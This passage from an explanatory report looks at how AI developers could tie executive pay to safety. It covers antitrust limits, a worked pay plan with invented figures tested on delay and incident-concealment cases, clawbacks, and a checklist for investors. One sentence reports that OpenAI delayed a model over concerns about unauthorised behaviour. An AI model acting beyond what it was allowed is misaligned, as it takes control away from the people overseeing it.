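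The three years the Justice Department set for the programme ended in March 2026, so a board shouldn't count on getting the credit for a new case. Under separate guidance, which was revised in September 2024 and has no end date, prosecutors should consider how a company's pay system rewards compliance and punishes misconduct. Neither policy would help much with AI safety, because a developer can release a dangerous model without committing a crime.

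### Why developers can't simply agree on terms

The main legal obstacle to common safety conditions on pay is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. AI developers compete to hire the same researchers, so an agreement on how much to pay them is a form of price-fixing. Such an agreement is illegal even if it is well intended, and it can be a crime. In April 2025 a federal jury in Nevada convicted a home-nursing executive of conspiring to fix nurses' wages.

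An agreement that covered only safety conditions, and let each company decide how much to pay, would be easier to defend. A court might weigh its benefits against its harm to competition. But a forfeiture condition makes an award less valuable, so if every developer agreed to impose the same one, an engineer could argue that they conspired to cut her pay.

In September 2026, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. The case concerns products rather than wages, and filing a lawsuit doesn't prove an agreement. But if public statements can lead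 to a claim, a signed agreement on pay would give plaintiffs far better evidence.

A government can impose common terms without this problem, as bank regulators and California's wildfire law have done. Until one does, each developer has to choose its own. It can publish its clauses for others to copy, as long as the companies don't promise one another to adopt them.

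## A worked pay plan tested on four cases

The illustrative plan below uses invented figures. It applies a gate, a holding period and a forfeiture rule to an imagined executive, the head of research at a listed developer. She has a salary of $1 million, a target bonus of $1 million and an equity award of $20 million a year, and she already owns $200 million in shares.

Those sums are plausible for an executive who isn't a founder. *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, had a salary of $720,250 in 2025. Rao joined in 2024 and received options on 1.4 million shares. At the first-day closing price of $97.17, those shares would be worth $136 million, before subtracting the cost of exercising the options. The plan could not influence a founder with $23 billion of shares, who would lose more than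 $1 billion from the 5% price fall used here.

### The terms and the four cases

The plan has four terms:

- She gets no bonus unless an outside verifier confirms that every release that year followed the company's safety framework.
- Half of each equity award vests during the year. The board holds the other half for five years, and then it vests all at once.
- The board cancels everything it is holding if she conceals a safety incident or breaks the framework.
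- She loses nothing under the plan for an incident that she reports within three days of learning about it.

The board grants each award in January as a fixed number of units. Assume that she meets her other bonus goals, that a safety delay doesn't count against them, and that the plan is new, so the board holds nothing from earlier years.

| Case | Cancelled under the plan | Lost through the share price |
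|---|---|---|
| Release on time, no incident | Nothing | Nothing |
| Three-month delay, share price falls 5% | Nothing | $11 million |
| Incident reported at once, share price falls 5% | Nothing | $11 million |
| Incident concealed, found after four years | $40 million | Up to $10 million, if she still owns her original shares |

If she releases on time and nothing goes wrong, she earns $22 million, of which the board holds $10 million. The delay costs her $10 million on the shares she already owns, which is ten times her bonus, and another $1 million on that year's award. Concealment costs her the half that the board held from each of four awards. Those halves were worth a total of $40 million when the board granted them.

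### What the plan does about delay

Suppose the framework allows a release but she has doubts about the model. She keeps her bonus whether she waits or releases it, so the plan gives her no reason to wait, and her shares give her an $11 million incentive to release it.

The plan gives her more reason to delay when the framework requires it. If she releases the model anyway, she risks her bonus and her held awards. In the first year those come to $11 million, exactly what the delay would cost her, so even certain detection would only make the two choices equal. By the fifth year the board holds $50 million of her awards, and she has $51 million to lose. The delay would then cost her about $13 million, because the held awards would fall in value too. She would do better to obey the framework if she thought the chance of getting caught was more than about one in four.

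Nobody can say in advance that a delay will cost 5%. Alphabet's shares fell 4.44% on July 16, 2026, when its Gemini 3.5 Pro model was months behind schedule, according to the Chinese news report *推迟发布旗舰AI模型，谷歌重挫4.44%* (陈, 2026). But the model's performance had reportedly disappointed the company, so investors may have been reacting to that as well as to the delay. *Gemini AI model delays put Alphabet under pressure ahead of Q2 earnings* (The News International, 2026) reported that month that investors were also worried about the return on Alphabet's data centres.

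Anthropic's shares moved the other way. On November 30 the company said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened. That is only an opening price, and the delay may not explain the rise, because rumours that Anthropic had found ways to defeat encryption had circulated over the weekend.

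A 7% rise would add $14 million to the value of the imagined executive's existing shares. If she thought a 7% rise and a 5% fall were equally likely, she would expect to gain $2 million on those shares by waiting. A board should still test its plan against a fall, because she will be most tempted to go ahead when waiting seems likely to lower the share price.

The fall might be smaller if competitors had to wait as well. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own. If a law imposed the longer period on every developer, investors would have less reason to fear that one company was losing its lead.

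### Reporting an incident or hiding it

The plan takes nothing from an executive who reports an incident promptly, but the news could still cost her $11 million through the share price. If she hides it, she avoids that loss for now but risks $40 million. On money alone, she does better by reporting if she thinks the chance of discovery within four years is above about 28% (11 ÷ 40). If the news wouldn't affect the share price, even a small chance of discovery is enough to make reporting the better choice.

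Leniency from prosecutors depends on the chance of discovery too. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Self-Reporting Schemes Deter Corporate Crime?*, it gives a company a reason to find and report a crime when there is a real threat that the authorities will detect it.

The penalty also changes with the share price. If the price halved after the fourth award, the held units would be worth only $20 million, so the penalty would be weakest at a company already in trouble. She would also have received four bonuses by then, worth $4 million, which the board would have to claw back. ExxonMobil's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) describes a useful model, in which the board may reclaim bonuses after a serious restatement of financial or operating results. An AI developer could word its clawback to cover misreported safety results.

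A more serious flaw appears once she has stayed silent for a while. After two years the board holds $20 million, and the protection for prompt reports has expired. If confessing costs her the whole $20 million, she does better to keep quiet unless she puts the chance of discovery by the end of year four above 50%. If a late confession cost only a quarter of the held awards, or $5 million, that threshold would drop to 12.5%. (Both figures leave out the share price and the possibility that the company fires her.)

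Economic models of law enforcement support penalizing people who confess, but less than people who are caught. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell show that self-reporting saves the cost of finding offenders, and that those who report face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one. Angelucci and Han model companies that report their own employees' misconduct and find it best to reduce the company's penalty only partly.

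Those models concern wrongdoing, so they aren't evidence against waiving the penalty for an honest mistake that is reported promptly. But as written, the plan would let her skip a required test, report the resulting incident within three days and claim that her report protects her held awards. The terms need to state that a prompt report doesn't excuse breaking the framework, although it could reduce the penalty.

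### Compensating her for a delay

The board could add an offset award, which would repay what she loses on her existing shares when the safety committee orders a delay. This would cost the company $10 million in this case, or $100 million if ten executives had similar holdings.

Shareholders would probably object, since they would have lost 5% too and nobody would repay them. ExxonMobil refuses to give executives extra shares to make up for a fall in the price, arguing that doing so would "undermine the long-term view that executives are expected to adopt". This argument is good for ordinary losses, because an executive has less reason to avoid bad decisions if the company makes up her losses. It is weaker for a safety delay, where the board wants her to accept a lower share price and she can protect the value of her existing shares by refusing.

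The bigger problem is that she could present other delays as safety delays. If her model were late because it performed badly, and the shares fell 4.44% as Alphabet's did, she would get $8.9 million if the committee found a safety problem. The award is also one-sided, because she keeps the $14 million if the price rises 7% and the company repays her if it falls 5%. If the two outcomes were equally likely, she could expect to make $7 million from any delay, whether or not it made the model safer.

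Paying only for delays that she opposed would prevent some of this, but it would discourage her from asking for a delay. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026 after its own researchers raised concerns. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. An offset award should cover that kind of decision. But OpenAI's shares weren't listed, so its board would have had no daily price to calculate the loss from.

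A more careful version would repay half the loss a year later, and only to the extent that the shares still trailed those of similar companies. The safety committee would have to record what the tests found and whether the model was otherwise ready. She would still lose up to $5 million from a justified delay, but would gain less by inventing a reason to delay.

The company could get a similar result at no cost by having her sell half her existing shares on dates fixed in advance. The delay would then cost her $5 million on those shares. She would also lose half as much on them in a disaster.

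### Holding back more, or for longer

ExxonMobil holds half of each executive's share award for five years and the other half for ten, and describes this as the longest restriction in any industry. Its chief executive, Darren Woods, has shares and units worth about $228 million, or 111 times his salary of $2.06 million. That is close to the imagined executive's $200 million. But 82% of Woods's holding is unvested, so his board could cancel roughly $187 million of it. The imagined executive's board could cancel only $10 million in the first year and never more than $50 million, measured at grant value.

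If the imagined developer held half of each award for ten years instead of five, it would gain nothing in the concealment case, because after four years it would be holding half of four awards, worth $40 million, under either plan. The longer period matters only for incidents that surface after more than five years.

She would also want more money for waiting. Suppose she asks for 10% more for each extra year. The company would have to raise the held half from $10 million to $16.1 million (10 × 1.1⁵), so the longer period would cost it $6.1 million a year. For the same money, it could hold the whole award for five years. The half she now receives during the year would rise to $16.1 million, and the other half would stay at $10 million. These are the amounts the board could cancel, at grant value:

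| Incident found after | Half held for 5 years | Half held for 10 years | Whole award held for 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | $40 million | $64 million | $104 million |
| 6 years | $50 million | $97 million | $131 million |
| 10 years | $50 million | $161 million | $131 million |

Holding the whole award for five years puts more money at risk for any fault found within about eight years. A developer that expects to find most faults sooner than that should hold back more of each award before it lengthens the wait.

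A board could abuse either change to keep people quiet. ExxonMobil considers the large "buyout" hurdle created by its long restrictions an advantage, because a competitor would have to replace a lot of unvested pay to hire someone away. Its executive officers need the compensation committee's approval to keep their outstanding awards if they retire before 65. An AI developer with a similar term could threaten to take more than $100 million from a head of research who wanted to resign over safety. She should therefore keep her held awards after she leaves, subject only to the original forfeiture conditions. ExxonMobil's awards already work much like this after normal retirement, and the company can cancel them for misconduct it discovers up to ten years later.

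The executive could weaken the plan too. If she borrowed against her held awards and spent the money, the board might face a dispute with her lender when it tried to cancel the awards. If she bought financial protection against a fall in the share price, she would be protected from losses caused by a delay, but also from losses caused by a disaster. ExxonMobil bans both practices. A developer that copied the ban would keep its executives exposed to both kinds of loss.

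### A checklist for published terms

An investor or journalist can check any plan against these questions, using the proxy statement and the award agreements. The plan tested here would do badly on the second question and, in its first year, on the third as well.

1. How much does the executive own, and how much of it can the board cancel? The headline pay figure can mislead. Stanciuc reports that Alphabet's Sundar Pichai made $10.9 million in 2025 by the usual measure and $213.9 million by one that includes changes in the value of unvested stock.
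2. What would a 5% fall in the share price cost her, and does anything in the plan make up for a delay on safety grounds?
3. How much money would the board still be holding two, four and six years after a release?
4. Which acts cost her that money, and do they include concealment and breaking the safety framework even when no harm follows?
5. Who confirms that she met the conditions, and can she influence that person's appointment or pay?
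6. What does she lose if she reports an incident promptly, and what does she lose if she reports it late?
7. Does she keep her held awards if she resigns or criticises the company?
8. Will the company publish the verifier's findings and any pay it cancelled?
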